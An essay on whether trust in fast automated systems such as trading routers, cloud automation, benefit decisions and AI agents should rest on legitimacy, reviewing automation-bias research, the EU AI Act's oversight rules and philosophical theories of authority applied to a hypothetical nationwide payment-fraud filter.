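# Legitimacy and trust in automated infrastructure that outpaces human oversight

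## Trusting systems that act before people can check them

Automated infrastructure is machinery and software that carries out a public or commercial function without waiting for a person to approve each step. Examples include aircraft collision avoidance, electronic stock markets, power-grid protection, mass benefit decisions and fleets of AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own). Many of these systems act before anyone can check what they do. The usual responses to this concern are to test the systems more rigorously or to put a person in charge of them. Another view is that trust should depend on legitimacy, meaning whether a system acts under rightful authority and whether somebody answers for what it does.

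On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital had 212 small orders from retail customers to process. Because of a fault, its automated router, which breaks customers' orders into pieces and sends them to market, sent millions of orders in 45 minutes. The SEC, the US securities regulator, counted more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million.

The SEC found that an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails identifying an error before the market opened, but that Knight had not designed the emails as alerts and did not act on them. According to Quimbee's case brief, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, orders then kept flowing while technology staff looked for the fault. The firm's risk-monitoring tool was not linked to order entry, so nothing stopped the orders automatically when Knight exceeded its own capital limits.

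### The oversight window

The oversight window is the time between a system's first wrong action and serious harm. Anyone who is to prevent the harm has to notice the fault, decide what to do and do it, all inside the window. Oversight in time therefore requires that

detection time + decision time + action time < oversight window.

If noticing a fault, finding its cause and stopping it take longer in total than the fault takes to do harm, even an able supervisor will be too late. Knight Capital lost time at each step. Staff did not treat the emails they received as a warning, they had to find the fault before they could fix it, and no limit cut off the orders in the meantime.

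People may fail to stop an automated system in time because it acts too fast or because they notice the problem too late. Norbert Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) gives an example of each. A car may hit a wall before its driver can react, and the owner of an automated bottle factory may go bankrupt because he learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory owner has months to act, but an off switch doesn't help him because detecting the problem takes even longer. Wiener compared his position to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which the muscles work but send back no information about where the limbs are.

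The window is also hard to locate when systems feed other systems. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, traced its October 2025 outage to a hidden timing fault in the automation that maintains the network addresses of its database service. The automation left one regional address record empty and then failed to repair it. A recap by the blogger Vonng puts the database errors at just under three hours, from 23:48 to 02:40. New servers failed to launch until 10:36 and network connections kept failing until 14:09, so most of the disruption, by duration, came after the first fault was over.

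### Speed, volume and incomprehensibility

Automated systems outpace people in more than one way. The most obvious is reaction time, since a system can act and cause harm before a person can respond.

The volume of actions can also prevent people from checking them, even when each one alone might leave plenty of time. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* argues that one more automated decision costs next to nothing, while holding someone to account for it takes attention to the particular case. Its example is a claim-review system at the American health insurer Cigna, which reportedly let physicians deny claims in batches at an average of 1.2 seconds each. A physician signed every denial, but it is hard to believe that anyone read a file in that time.

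A reviewer with a single case and plenty of time may still be unable to understand an automated decision. Wiener thought that with automatic programming, designers and operators lose their grasp of many of the steps by which a machine reaches its conclusions, and may understand its work only long after it is done. Tshilidzi Marwala takes up this problem in the United Nations University's *Rational Opacity* (2026), arguing that a person whom an AI system refuses a loan, a benefit or parole has no real appeal if nobody can explain the refusal. Setting limits beforehand can help when a system acts too fast for people to react, and adding staff can help when there are too many decisions to review, but neither does much when the staff cannot interpret a decision.

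If a system performed 1,000,000 actions a day and a reviewer could check each one in 2 minutes, checking them all would take about 33,300 hours, a full day's work for some 4,170 reviewers on 8-hour days. Few operators would pay for that, since it would remove most of the reason for automating.

Reviewers who cannot check every action can check a random sample. Suppose they draw 3,000 actions, spend 100 hours on them and find no fault. If the true fault rate is *p*, the chance of drawing 3,000 sound actions in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three: after *n* draws without a fault, the fault rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. The reviewers can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is under 0.1%, but in a system that takes a million actions a day, that still allows up to about 1,000 faults a day.

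Even that ceiling is too low unless reviewers recognise every fault they see. If they catch only half, it doubles to 2,000 faults a day. The ceiling also doesn't show who the faults affect. If the system wrongs the same 500 people every day, a sample of 3,000 will miss all of them about 22% of the time.

A larger sample would make these estimates more precise, but it would not show whether the rule itself is legitimate. Suppose the system decides which households lose power when supply runs short, and its rule cuts off poorer districts first. Reviewers compare each action with the rule, so they would pass every cut that follows it, and the system could get a perfect score even if nobody with the authority to set the rule had chosen it.

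### Why a named supervisor does not close the gap

Operators often respond by naming a person who must approve the output or who can stop the machine. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge identified the weakness of this approach in 1983, when she argued that automation leaves people with monitoring, the job they do worst. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites her alongside Ben Green, who argued in 2022 that human oversight policies for government algorithms work in practice as rubber stamps.

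Part of the explanation is automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated output and discount evidence against it. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) describes flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots missed problems that the automation had missed, or followed its faulty prompts. Error rates were around 55% even when the pilots could have checked information that would have exposed the error. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column in The Straits Times, describes an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object. The bias also appears with newer tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants on an AI-assisted labelling task. Participants corrected the AI's wrong suggestions less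 often when a correction took extra effort, and also when they had a favourable view of AI.

The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine tested online crowdworkers on tasks they knew nothing about and had no stake in. Three of the nine gave experts a task from their own work and found a much weaker effect, and the four that found no effect all used experts on suitable tasks. Supervisors who know the job and care about the result therefore probably resist automation bias much better than the most prominent studies suggest.

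Such supervisors may not stay that good, because expertise comes from practice and the machine now does the work that gave them practice. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports that in his own experiments, people who had come to rely on direct answers from an AI later failed to spot even obvious errors.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on how well people and AI perform together. It pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The combinations outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*) but fell 0.23 standard deviations short of whichever of the two was better alone (95% interval, 0.07 to 0.39).

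For supervision, the average matters less than whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments, the AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people with 55%, and the two together with 69%. On pictures of birds, people were 81% accurate, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the machine. If that is right, human approval helps least where the AI outperforms people, which is also where operators have most reason to automate.

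*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss disappeared when the analysis included only studies from 2022–23. The loss reappeared in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a successor covering generative AI that drew 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier set. Combinations again beat people alone (*g* = 0.53) but fell short of the better of people or AI alone (*g* = −0.35). These results call for some caution because only 171 of the effect sizes bear on the second comparison, AI agents did the searching and extraction, and people checked just 30 papers at each stage.

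Both analyses also measure average performance, mostly on tasks where people had time to think. An operator may accept slightly worse results on ordinary days in order to have a supervisor present for a rare disaster, and these experiments hardly test whether that trade-off is worthwhile. They do weaken the assumption that having a person at the end of the process is enough to make it safer.

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls the operator's position a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper that the Financial Times column quotes. The human operator may absorb the moral and legal responsibility when the whole system fails, much as the front of a car crumples to absorb the force of a crash. A supervisor who had two seconds to act, or 1.2 seconds a file, is convenient to blame but could have prevented very little.

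### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law nonetheless makes human supervision a general duty for high-risk AI. *Article 14*, as presented on the European Commission's page, requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and halt the system safely with a stop button or similar control. They must also stay aware of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in policing and border control.

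The drafters clearly knew the research, but the measures need only be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context. The article sets no response time and no ratio of reviewers to decisions. A provider could fit a working stop button to a system that gives people only two seconds to intervene. It is unclear whether people would then "effectively" oversee it, or what a safe halt would mean for equipment that is steering two aircraft apart.

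As of October 2026 these duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, starts them on 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under Annex I. The Annex III uses, which include critical infrastructure, previously had a deadline of 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. High-risk systems already in use by the new dates are exempt unless their designs change significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

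The same regulation narrows what counts as a "safety component", which is one of the ways a system can be classed as high-risk. Software meant solely for efficiency, performance or automation no longer qualifies, and the provider determines what the software is for. Some of the software that controls infrastructure from day to day may therefore never come under Article 14.

### Reliance, trust and legitimacy

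Reliance means acting on the expectation that something will work, as drivers do when they cross a bridge. Trust is reliance on an agent or institution that people also expect to honour its obligations, so its failure counts as a wrong as well as a fault. If the bridge falls because the highway authority faked its inspections, drivers have a grievance against the authority but not against the bridge itself.

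In *AI and Trust* (2023), the security technologist Bruce Schneier distinguishes interpersonal trust from social trust. He says interpersonal trust rests on a person's character and intentions, while laws and security technologies produce social trust, which he equates with reliability and predictability. Much of his social trust is plain reliance by the definitions above. But he adds, as those definitions do not, that people sometimes have no choice but to entrust themselves to whoever holds power over them, such as the only police force in town.

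Power is legitimate in the normative sense when someone rightfully holds and exercises it, whatever people believe. Perceived legitimacy is the belief, among those subject to the power, that it is rightful. Neither is the same as working well, since a legitimate tax office can be badly run and a protection racket can run efficiently. An operator who uses software to stop a benefit or suspend trading in a share exercises power over people, who can ask what right the operator has to do so. A bridge, by contrast, exercises no power over the drivers who cross it.

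The claim that legitimacy should govern trust in such systems has three versions. The strongest, that legitimacy is the only test, is hard to defend as it stands. A parliament could authorise a collision-avoidance system after full debate and with every right of appeal, but nobody should fly with that system if it steers one pair of aircraft in a thousand into each other.

On a more moderate version, a system deserves trust only if it is both reliable and legitimate, meaning that it acts under rightful, answerable authority. Marwala comes close to this view when he argues that a statistically optimal decision can still be unjust if nobody can explain it, contest it or answer for it. Since no one can approve each action of a very fast system, the authority would have to be a standing mandate that covers a class of actions in advance and states their aims and limits. This version is hardest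 to defend when systems work very well without a mandate. Its defenders have to explain why people should withhold trust from those systems, rather than just complain to whoever installed them.

The remaining version is the empirical claim that people trust the systems they think are legitimate. Survey experiments can test it. It could be true even if both of the others are false, because people might trust a system for reasons that do not justify trusting it.

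### The case for other tests, and the tool objection

The simplest case for trusting a system is that it is reliable. Passengers on a collision course want equipment that works, and can ask later who authorised it. Engineers can measure reliability and improve it, and the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled suggest that requiring a person's approval can worsen a good machine's results. But somebody chose what each system does reliably, including the rule that the power-cut system above follows perfectly.

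Explanations do better here because they can expose a bad rule that no sample of correct applications would reveal. They also give people something to appeal against. The evidence that they help people supervise is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. In 2026 they found larger gains over people working alone when the AI gave explanations, though they call that analysis exploratory. Spatola cites Stanford work finding that explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, chiefly when following the explanation is easier than doing the task unaided and when the user has a reason to make the effort. An explanation that people can read only after the chance to intervene has passed is valuable for redress, but it does not prevent the harm.

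Those who favour human control can ask for much more than a named person to hold responsible. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out two conditions. Under "tracking", the system's behaviour responds to human reasons. Under "tracing", someone can follow the behaviour back to a person who understood the system and could influence it. A manager who carries the responsibility but can neither understand nor change the system fails tracing. Most supervision does not meet this standard. According to the book, a system also fails tracking if it runs autonomously and allows intervention only in extreme cases, which would rule out nearly every system that acts too fast for people to check. A looser reading would let designers build the human reasons in beforehand, but the system's legitimacy would then depend on whose reasons they were and who gave the designers the right to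 use them.

The tool objection is more fundamental, because it denies that a system is the kind of thing that can be legitimate. In Schneier's version, AIs are not people and have no agency. People build, train and control them, and some human is always responsible for what they do, so the public needs trustworthy controllers. By the same reasoning, only Knight could be called legitimate or illegitimate, because its router was a tool like a hammer.

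Most of this objection seems right, and the claim about legitimacy can be restated to accommodate it. Asking whether a system is legitimate then means asking whether its operator has the authority to exercise this power by this means. That question still matters because an operator's general authority does not extend to every tool it might use. A lawful police force can use an unlawful device, and a benefits office entitled to decide claims may not be entitled to delegate those decisions to software. The objection is also hard to reconcile with Elish's point, because if some human is always responsible, organisations will be tempted to put forward one who could not have intervened. Schneier expects his premise to hold for the near future but allows that it may not hold forever.

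## What theories of legitimacy require

If a system's legitimacy depends on whether its operator may exercise a particular power by particular means, we need an account of what would give the operator that authority. Philosophers and social scientists have proposed several answers, mostly with states in mind. These answers may also apply to smaller bodies, since the Encyclopedia of the Philosophy of Law and Social Philosophy's *Legitimacy* treats legitimacy as the basic standard for any organisation that governs people, down to a local municipality.

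The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* separates three questions that people easily confuse: when a state may coerce people, when they have a duty to obey it, and who has a right to rule through it. With automated systems, coercion is often the main issue. When software blocks a payment, it doesn't order the customer to do anything, but the customer still wants to know what entitles anyone to block it.

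To compare the theories, suppose a private company runs a filter that screens every bank payment in a country, about 10 million a day. The filter decides within a tenth of a second whether a payment is fraudulent, and no person reviews its decisions one by one. About 2,000 payments a day are frauds. The filter stops 95% of them and wrongly stops about 1 honest payment in 10,000. Every bank subscribes, so customers cannot avoid it, and the company can change the rules whenever it likes. No law forbids the filter, but no parliament, regulator or court has authorised it.

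### Legitimacy as belief

The sociologist Max Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization, Part III. Economy and Society*, treated legitimacy as a fact about what people believe. In his sense, a system of authority is legitimate if enough people treat its claim to rule as valid and behave accordingly. He wanted to explain why power lasts. He thought that habit, self-interest, affection and ideals all keep people obedient but are not reliable enough even together, so every system of authority also tries to cultivate a belief that it is rightful.

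He sorted these beliefs into three pure types. People accept legal authority because they believe that a set of rules is legal and that office-holders have the right to give orders under them. They accept traditional authority because they hold old customs sacred, and charismatic authority because they are devoted to an exceptional person.

The payment filter may not count as authority in Weber's sense. He held that a monopolist's ability to dictate terms gives it power but not, by itself, authority. In one of his examples, a big bank that can force other banks into a cartel has authority over them only if it gives them orders that they obey simply because they are orders. The filter's customers are not obeying orders, and many have no belief about whether it is rightful because they have never heard of it. They keep using their banks, but this proves little, since Weber recognised that people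 often submit because they have no acceptable alternative.

When customers know about the filter and trust it because it keeps succeeding, their belief in it is close to what Weber called charismatic, although he reserved charisma for people. He observed that a charismatic leader who fails for long enough is likely to lose his authority.

An operator could pass this test without changing its system if enough people came to think the system rightful. In *The Legitimation of Power*, the British political theorist David Beetham (1991) objected to this kind of test and called Weber's influence on the subject "an almost unqualified disaster". If legitimacy is only belief, the powerful can produce it with good public relations, and poor public relations must explain why the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell in 1989.

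Beetham argued that power is legitimate when people's existing beliefs would justify it, whether or not anyone has drawn that conclusion. He used British elections as an example. The voting system was producing results increasingly out of line with the votes cast, although the country believed elections should be representative. He argued that the system began to lose legitimacy before the public acknowledged it.

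Beetham set three conditions:

- **Legality:** power conforms to established rules.
- **Justifiability:** rulers and ruled share beliefs that justify those rules. The power must come from a source that the society accepts, its holders must have suitable qualities, and it must serve a general interest as well as their own.
- **Expressed consent:** the people subject to the power show their agreement by some recognised act, such as voting, swearing an oath or signing a contract.

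Power that breaks the rules is illegitimate. Power whose rules shared beliefs cannot justify has a legitimacy deficit, which is a weaker charge.

The payment filter breaks no law and clearly serves a general interest, but its customers could not name an accepted source for the company's power. They have signed contracts with their banks, and Beetham counted contracts as consent even when people sign them out of self-interest. Still, a contract with a bank is weak evidence of consent to the power of another company that the customer may not know exists. The filter therefore has a legitimacy deficit, which the company could reduce without reviewing any payments, by publishing its rules and winning public support for them.

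Beetham's conditions measure power against the beliefs of its own society. He accepted that in earlier societies some men could consent on behalf of their wives and tenants, so power that most people now would call unjust could be legitimate by his standard. He would probably not have minded this criticism, because he was doing social science and left moral justification to philosophers. But his conditions cannot settle whether anyone ought to accept the filter.

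### Consent and services nobody can leave

John Locke thought that people are naturally free and equal, so nobody can come under another's political power without agreeing to it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains, he allowed this agreement to be express or tacit. But he held that a government that violates natural law is illegitimate even if people have consented to it.

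David Hume objected that almost all actual states began in violence and that real consent to government is not feasible. He compared tacit consent by residence to that of a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea. The man hardly consents to the captain's rule by staying on board. Bank customers face less danger, but they can escape the filter only by living on cash.

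An opt-out would supply genuine consent, and it would work well enough for some services. But a system that protects people only if it covers everyone cannot let individuals opt out. Fraudsters, for example, would be the first to opt out of a fraud filter, which would ruin it.

Immanuel Kant avoided the difficulty by asking whether everyone *could* have consented to a law, instead of whether they did. A filter that stops 95% of frauds might well pass this test. The American philosopher John Simmons objects that such arguments confuse whether a state is justified with whether it has the right to rule particular people. A state may be justified because having one is better than having none, but Simmons argues that it may rule only those who have actually consented. Similarly, a country may be better off with a payment filter, but that does not entitle a particular company to run it. Hardly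 any government meets Simmons's standard, and many readers will find it too strict. His distinction is still useful because the operator of a beneficial system is likely to defend itself by pointing to those benefits.

Christopher Wellman's account of legitimacy doesn't depend on consent. He argues that people have a duty to help others in need, so a state may restrict one person's liberty to benefit others. By the same reasoning, a careful customer who never falls for fraud might have to accept an occasional stopped payment to protect people who do. This explains why the careful customer should accept some filter, but again not why this company should run it.

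### Input, throughput and output

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from the participation of the governed, from output legitimacy, which comes from results. Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describes output legitimacy as a defence of the European Union, whose institutions answer to voters partly through the European Parliament and partly through national governments. On this defence, the Union could also earn legitimacy by solving problems, for example by establishing a common market. Vivien Schmidt later added throughput legitimacy, which comes from the quality of the procedure for making and applying rules.

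The payment filter has strong output legitimacy and no input legitimacy. Its throughput legitimacy depends on practices that its results do not show, such as whether the company tests new rules before using them and corrects mistakes when customers complain. Nobody can participate in a decision that takes a tenth of a second, so any participation has to come earlier, when people choose the rules.

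It is uncertain how much people care about participation for its own sake. Engel reports a laboratory experiment in which participants did a tedious task for a fixed income and were supposed to pay 30% of it in tax, which went to one of ten organisations. The experimenters picked the recipient at random unless participants paid a small sum to have a say. When participants could get more influence, they were willing to pay more for it and paid their tax more honestly. But most also expected, correctly, that they would like the recipients other participants chose. Engel concludes that they wanted input mainly to get the output they preferred. A game about student donations is weak evidence about governments, but it suggests that input and output legitimacy are harder to separate than Scharpf's terms imply.

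A deeper problem for output legitimacy is that somebody must decide what a good result is. At its present setting, the filter stops 1,900 frauds and about 1,000 honest payments a day. Suppose a more lenient setting would stop 1,700 frauds and 200 honest payments. The present setting then prevents 200 more frauds, but it also stops about 800 more customers from doing things like paying their rent or buying a train ticket. Engineers can measure these numbers precisely and still not know which setting is better.

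Utilitarian theories judge institutions by the total happiness they produce. The philosophers John Rawls and Jeremy Waldron objected that such theories may convince the people who gain but offer no argument to those who lose.

### Raz's service conception

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, the service conception, is that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people act on reasons they already have. It rests on three claims, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out from his earlier work. Under the dependence thesis, the case for an authority depends on reasons that apply to its subjects anyway, whatever the authority tells them. The normal justification thesis supplies the test. Put roughly as an inequality, A has authority over B when

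chance that B acts on the right reasons by following A > chance that B does so by judging alone.

Under the pre-emption thesis, A's directive then replaces some of B's own reasons instead of joining them as one more consideration.

*Democratic Obligations and Technological Threats to Legitimacy* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) illustrates this with a wildlife tour, where the guide decides when the group must stop taking pictures and leave. Suppose the guide judges the danger correctly 97% of the time and a tourist 90%. If she follows him only when they agree, she is always acting on her own judgement, so she is right 90% of the time. To benefit from his experience, she has to follow him when they disagree. The pooled experiments on people and AI fit this reasoning, since adding a person to a more accurate AI made the results worse.

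The service conception is more favourable than most theories to systems that act alone. Customers have good reasons to keep their money, and the filter protects it better than they could themselves. The test does not depend on who authorised the filter or whether anyone reviews individual payments, so a good record may be enough to pass it. Applying the theory here stretches it a little, because Raz was writing about directives and the filter just stops payments. He also limited the test to matters where getting the answer right is more important than deciding for oneself, but catching fraud is probably one of them.

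*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) adds that Raz's thesis only covers cases where people can judge the authority's performance independently. Customers would therefore need the filter's error figures, preferably not from the company alone. The figures would also have to be broken down by type of customer, because the test compares the authority with each person subject to it. The filter might have authority over a pensioner whom fraudsters often target, but not over a trader whose large, irregular payments it keeps stopping by mistake.

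Critics mostly doubt that a theory of good guidance can explain political authority. Scott Hershovitz argues in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* that the normal justification thesis is an inadequate test for it, partly because in a democracy the people who make binding decisions are largely the same people who must follow them. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that the theory cannot explain how democratic decisions might bind people for reasons other than their results. The theory is also hard to apply, because for many political choices nobody has enough evidence to show which option best serves everyone's reasons. The choice between the filter's two settings looks like one of them.

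### Public reason

Citizens who disagree deeply about religion and morality still coerce one another through the law. Rawls thought they therefore owed each other reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept, a requirement he called public reason. His liberal principle of legitimacy, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all citizens, "as reasonable and rational", can endorse. Legitimacy here is weaker than justice, so an unjust institution can still be legitimate.

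Rawls applied public reason mainly to constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice. A payment filter that can cut people off from their own money comes close to these, though it may seem too minor to count.

Whether the filter would pass depends on what reasonable people have to accept. It does fairly well if they must accept the reasons for it, because everyone has reason to want less fraud, but it fails if they must accept how it was produced, because no public procedure produced it. Gerald Gaus and others think it is enough for people to converge on the same decision for different reasons. Bank customers might converge on having a filter, though perhaps not on its present setting.

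Under any of these readings, a company could justify its rules once, without justifying how it handles each payment. But somebody has to be able to state the rules. If the filter works from patterns in data that even its designers cannot describe, the only reason they can give the public is the filter's record.

The weak point is the word "reasonable". Where people disagree deeply, requiring shared reasons means either dismissing many people as unreasonable or leaving a government very little it may legitimately do.

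### Expertise and the right to rule

Under both output legitimacy and the service conception, good performance can largely justify authority. The American philosopher David Estlund denies that it is sufficient. Rost cites his "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of thinking that superior knowledge automatically gives someone the right to govern. A dietician may know exactly what her neighbours ought to eat and still have no right to make them eat it. Likewise, the company may know better than any customer which payments are fraudulent. That makes it a good adviser, but it needs a further justification for stopping people's payments. For Estlund, democratic procedure can provide that justification.

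He still thinks quality matters, and he points out to those who base democracy on fairness alone that flipping a coin is fair too. He doesn't require actual consent, because under what he calls normative consent, a refusal can be invalid if refusing is wrong. When a flight attendant at a crash site tells passengers to help the injured, a passenger cannot escape her authority by declining to accept it. The company might argue that customers likewise cannot escape its authority by objecting to a filter that protects their neighbours. But the company claims a permanent power that other bodies could hold instead, whereas the flight attendant's authority ends with the emergency and she happens to be the person who is there.

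Raz replied that this kind of criticism shows only that expertise is not sufficient for political authority, and that it may still be necessary. That seems right, but it does not help the company, which has the expertise and lacks whatever else is necessary. Emergencies pose a harder challenge. Ross Mittiga and Fabienne Peter have both asked whether undemocratic decisions could be legitimate when the threat to people's lives is enormous, the evidence about what to do is robust and the democratic process is failing to act, but payment fraud doesn't meet those conditions.

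### Non-domination

The philosopher Philip Pettit bases legitimacy on freedom as non-domination, which means freedom from any agent's uncontrolled capacity to interfere in one's life, whether or not the agent uses it. A slave with a kind owner is still unfree, because the kindness could end at any time. According to Rost, Pettit holds that a state can coerce people without dominating them only if they share equally in controlling it.

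Rubel and colleagues describe Philip Pettit's "tough luck" test. Under this test, power is legitimate when people whose wishes it frustrates can blame bad luck, as someone might after losing a fair vote, and have no reason to suspect that the outcome was rigged against them.

The payment filter does badly by Pettit's standard, even if it performs well. The company could stop all payments to a newspaper or a political party, and nobody could prevent it. For Pettit, that power is domination even if the company has never used it this way and may never want to. To end the domination, customers would need rules that the company could not change on its own. They would also need contestability, the practical ability to challenge a decision or rule and have the challenge heard by someone who can change it. The filter's speed does not prevent either, because people can contest a rule before it takes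 effect and a stopped payment afterwards.

One doubt about the standard is that it treats a company that could abuse its power the same as one that abuses it every day, although the abusive company's customers have far more to complain about. Peter raises another doubt, which also applies to Rawls. Citizens can be badly informed or unreasonable, so a decision may reflect their will perfectly and still be too harmful to be legitimate.

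### Delegation to unelected bodies

Democracies already give considerable power to unelected officials, including central bankers and regulators. When elected bodies delegate, they transfer power to an agency, firm or system on terms they can monitor and revoke. Rost draws on two accounts of delegation. Giandomenico Majone traced the rise of the "regulatory state", in which independent expert bodies make some of the rules that legislatures used to make. Mark Thatcher and Alec Stone Sweet analysed why legislatures delegate and how they structure the arrangement.

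An unelected agency has only the authority that an elected legislature delegates to it. A central bank, for example, gets its right to set interest rates this way. Delegation requires that the legislature be able to monitor the bank and take the power back. Without monitoring, the legislature cannot tell whether the bank is keeping to its terms, so the terms no longer limit the bank. If the legislature cannot take the power back, later voters have no say over it.

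German constitutional law sets strict terms for exercising public power. Engel explains that any interference with freedom or property needs an explicit basis in a statute, and that the official who carries it out must be appointed through a chain that leads back to parliament. Private bodies may sometimes exercise public power, but only with a specific justification, such as superior expertise. The payment company has that expertise, but nobody has delegated any public power to it.

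This theory adapts most easily to machines, because legislatures do not approve a central bank's decisions one by one either. In effect, they give it a standing mandate. But a central bank makes a handful of major decisions a year, whereas the filter makes 10 million a day. If a regulator reviewed the filter every 90 days, the filter would wrongly stop about 90,000 honest payments between reviews. If a software update doubled the error rate just after a review, the filter would make about 90,000 additional mistakes before the regulator found out. The interval between reviews therefore has to suit the speed of the system.

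A legal power to revoke can also be unusable in practice. If banks have dismissed their own fraud teams and no other filter is available, switching this one off would let through another 1,900 frauds a day. Few ministers would do it, and the company would know that. A legislature that wants a usable power to revoke has to keep an alternative ready.

Legislatures also have reasons to make revocation difficult. They often delegate to restrict their own later choices. A central bank, for example, is better at keeping prices stable if ministers cannot order it to cut rates before an election. The theory has no threshold for when revocation is so difficult that the power has in effect been transferred permanently.

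### Where the theories disagree

Two changes to the example show the differences. In the first, parliament passes a statute authorising the filter, with regular reviews and a power to revoke the authorisation, but the software and its rules stay unchanged. In the second, a year later and with the statute still in force, the filter starts to miss most frauds and stop many more honest payments.

| Theory | No authorisation, excellent results | Authorisation, excellent results | Authorisation, poor results |
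|---|---|---|---|
| Weber | Perhaps not authority at all | Legitimate if people believe in its legality | Legitimate while the belief lasts |
| Beetham | Legitimacy deficit | Much smaller deficit | Deficit grows, because it no longer serves a general interest |
| Actual consent | Illegitimate for anyone who has not agreed | No change, unless voting counts as agreeing | No change |
| Input and output | Output only | Both | Input only |
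| Service conception | Legitimate for the customers it helps | No change | Illegitimate for most customers |
| Public reason | Depends on the reading | Legitimate if the statute respects the constitution | Probably still legitimate |
| Estlund | No right to rule | Legitimate if the procedure was democratic | Probably still legitimate |
| Non-domination | Illegitimate | Legitimate only if customers gain real control | No change |
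| Delegation | No mandate | Legitimate | Legitimate, but parliament should step in |

Some of these disagreements are only apparent. Weber and Beetham wanted to explain when people accept power, so they could agree with Pettit that the company dominates its customers while predicting that nobody will protest. Raz and Estlund do conflict, because both ask who has a right to direct other people. Under Raz's theory the statute adds nothing to a filter that already works, while under Estlund's it may supply all the legitimacy the filter lacked.

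Fabienne Peter tries to combine the two sides. As Rubel and colleagues explain her view, when people can establish which decision is right, that decision is legitimate because it is right. When they cannot, a decision is legitimate if it settles citizens' valid but conflicting claims acceptably. Rubel and colleagues largely agree, but warn that a truce between opposing groups is not always legitimate.

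On Peter's view, the filter has to settle two kinds of question. One is whether a particular payment is fraudulent, which has a correct answer that the company is better than anyone else at finding. The other is whether preventing one more fraud justifies stopping four honest payments, which no expert could look up. On her view, the customers' competing claims would have to settle that second question, but so far the company has settled it alone.

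## Can an automated system meet those requirements?

Suppose parliament authorises the payment filter and sets how many honest payments it may stop for each fraud it prevents. The company would then have a mandate, but a customer might still be unable to find out why the filter stopped her rent payment. Philosophers disagree about whether that lack of explanation would make the filter illegitimate.

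### The threat of algocracy

Algocracy is government in which algorithms make or shape public decisions. As John Danaher uses the term in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), officials may stay in charge while algorithms gather, sort and rank the information those officials use. He distinguishes two complaints about such systems. One is that institutions collect and use personal data covertly (hiddenness), which is mainly a matter of privacy. The other, which is his own concern, is that people cannot understand the basis for a system's decisions (opacity).

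His model is David Estlund's argument about epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. If good results make decisions legitimate, and one group is better than everyone else at finding them, it seems to follow that the group should rule. Estlund resists this conclusion because people are owed a justification they can understand, which the experts may be unable to give. Danaher makes a similar argument about software:

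1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to participate in them and understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems leaves people less room to do either.
3. Such reliance therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher illustrates the danger with Amazon's warehouses. The company's "chaotic storage" software puts each new item on whatever shelf has space, so unrelated products end up side by side. Workers know this saves space and time, but they cannot find anything until the software plots them a route. He fears that public decisions could come to depend on software in the same way, as governments adopt one useful system after another.

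The requirement that people understand decisions needs a standard for how much they must understand, since nobody understands everything a government does. Danaher says citizens must be able to scrutinise the factors a tax system uses to pick out likely evaders, and not just know that it does so, though they needn't be able to scrutinise every detail of the code. But he also holds that legitimacy depends on both results and procedure, and that one may have to be traded against the other. If so, a large enough improvement in results might make up for some loss of understanding. His argument therefore establishes that such a loss counts against legitimacy, though it may not be decisive in a given case.

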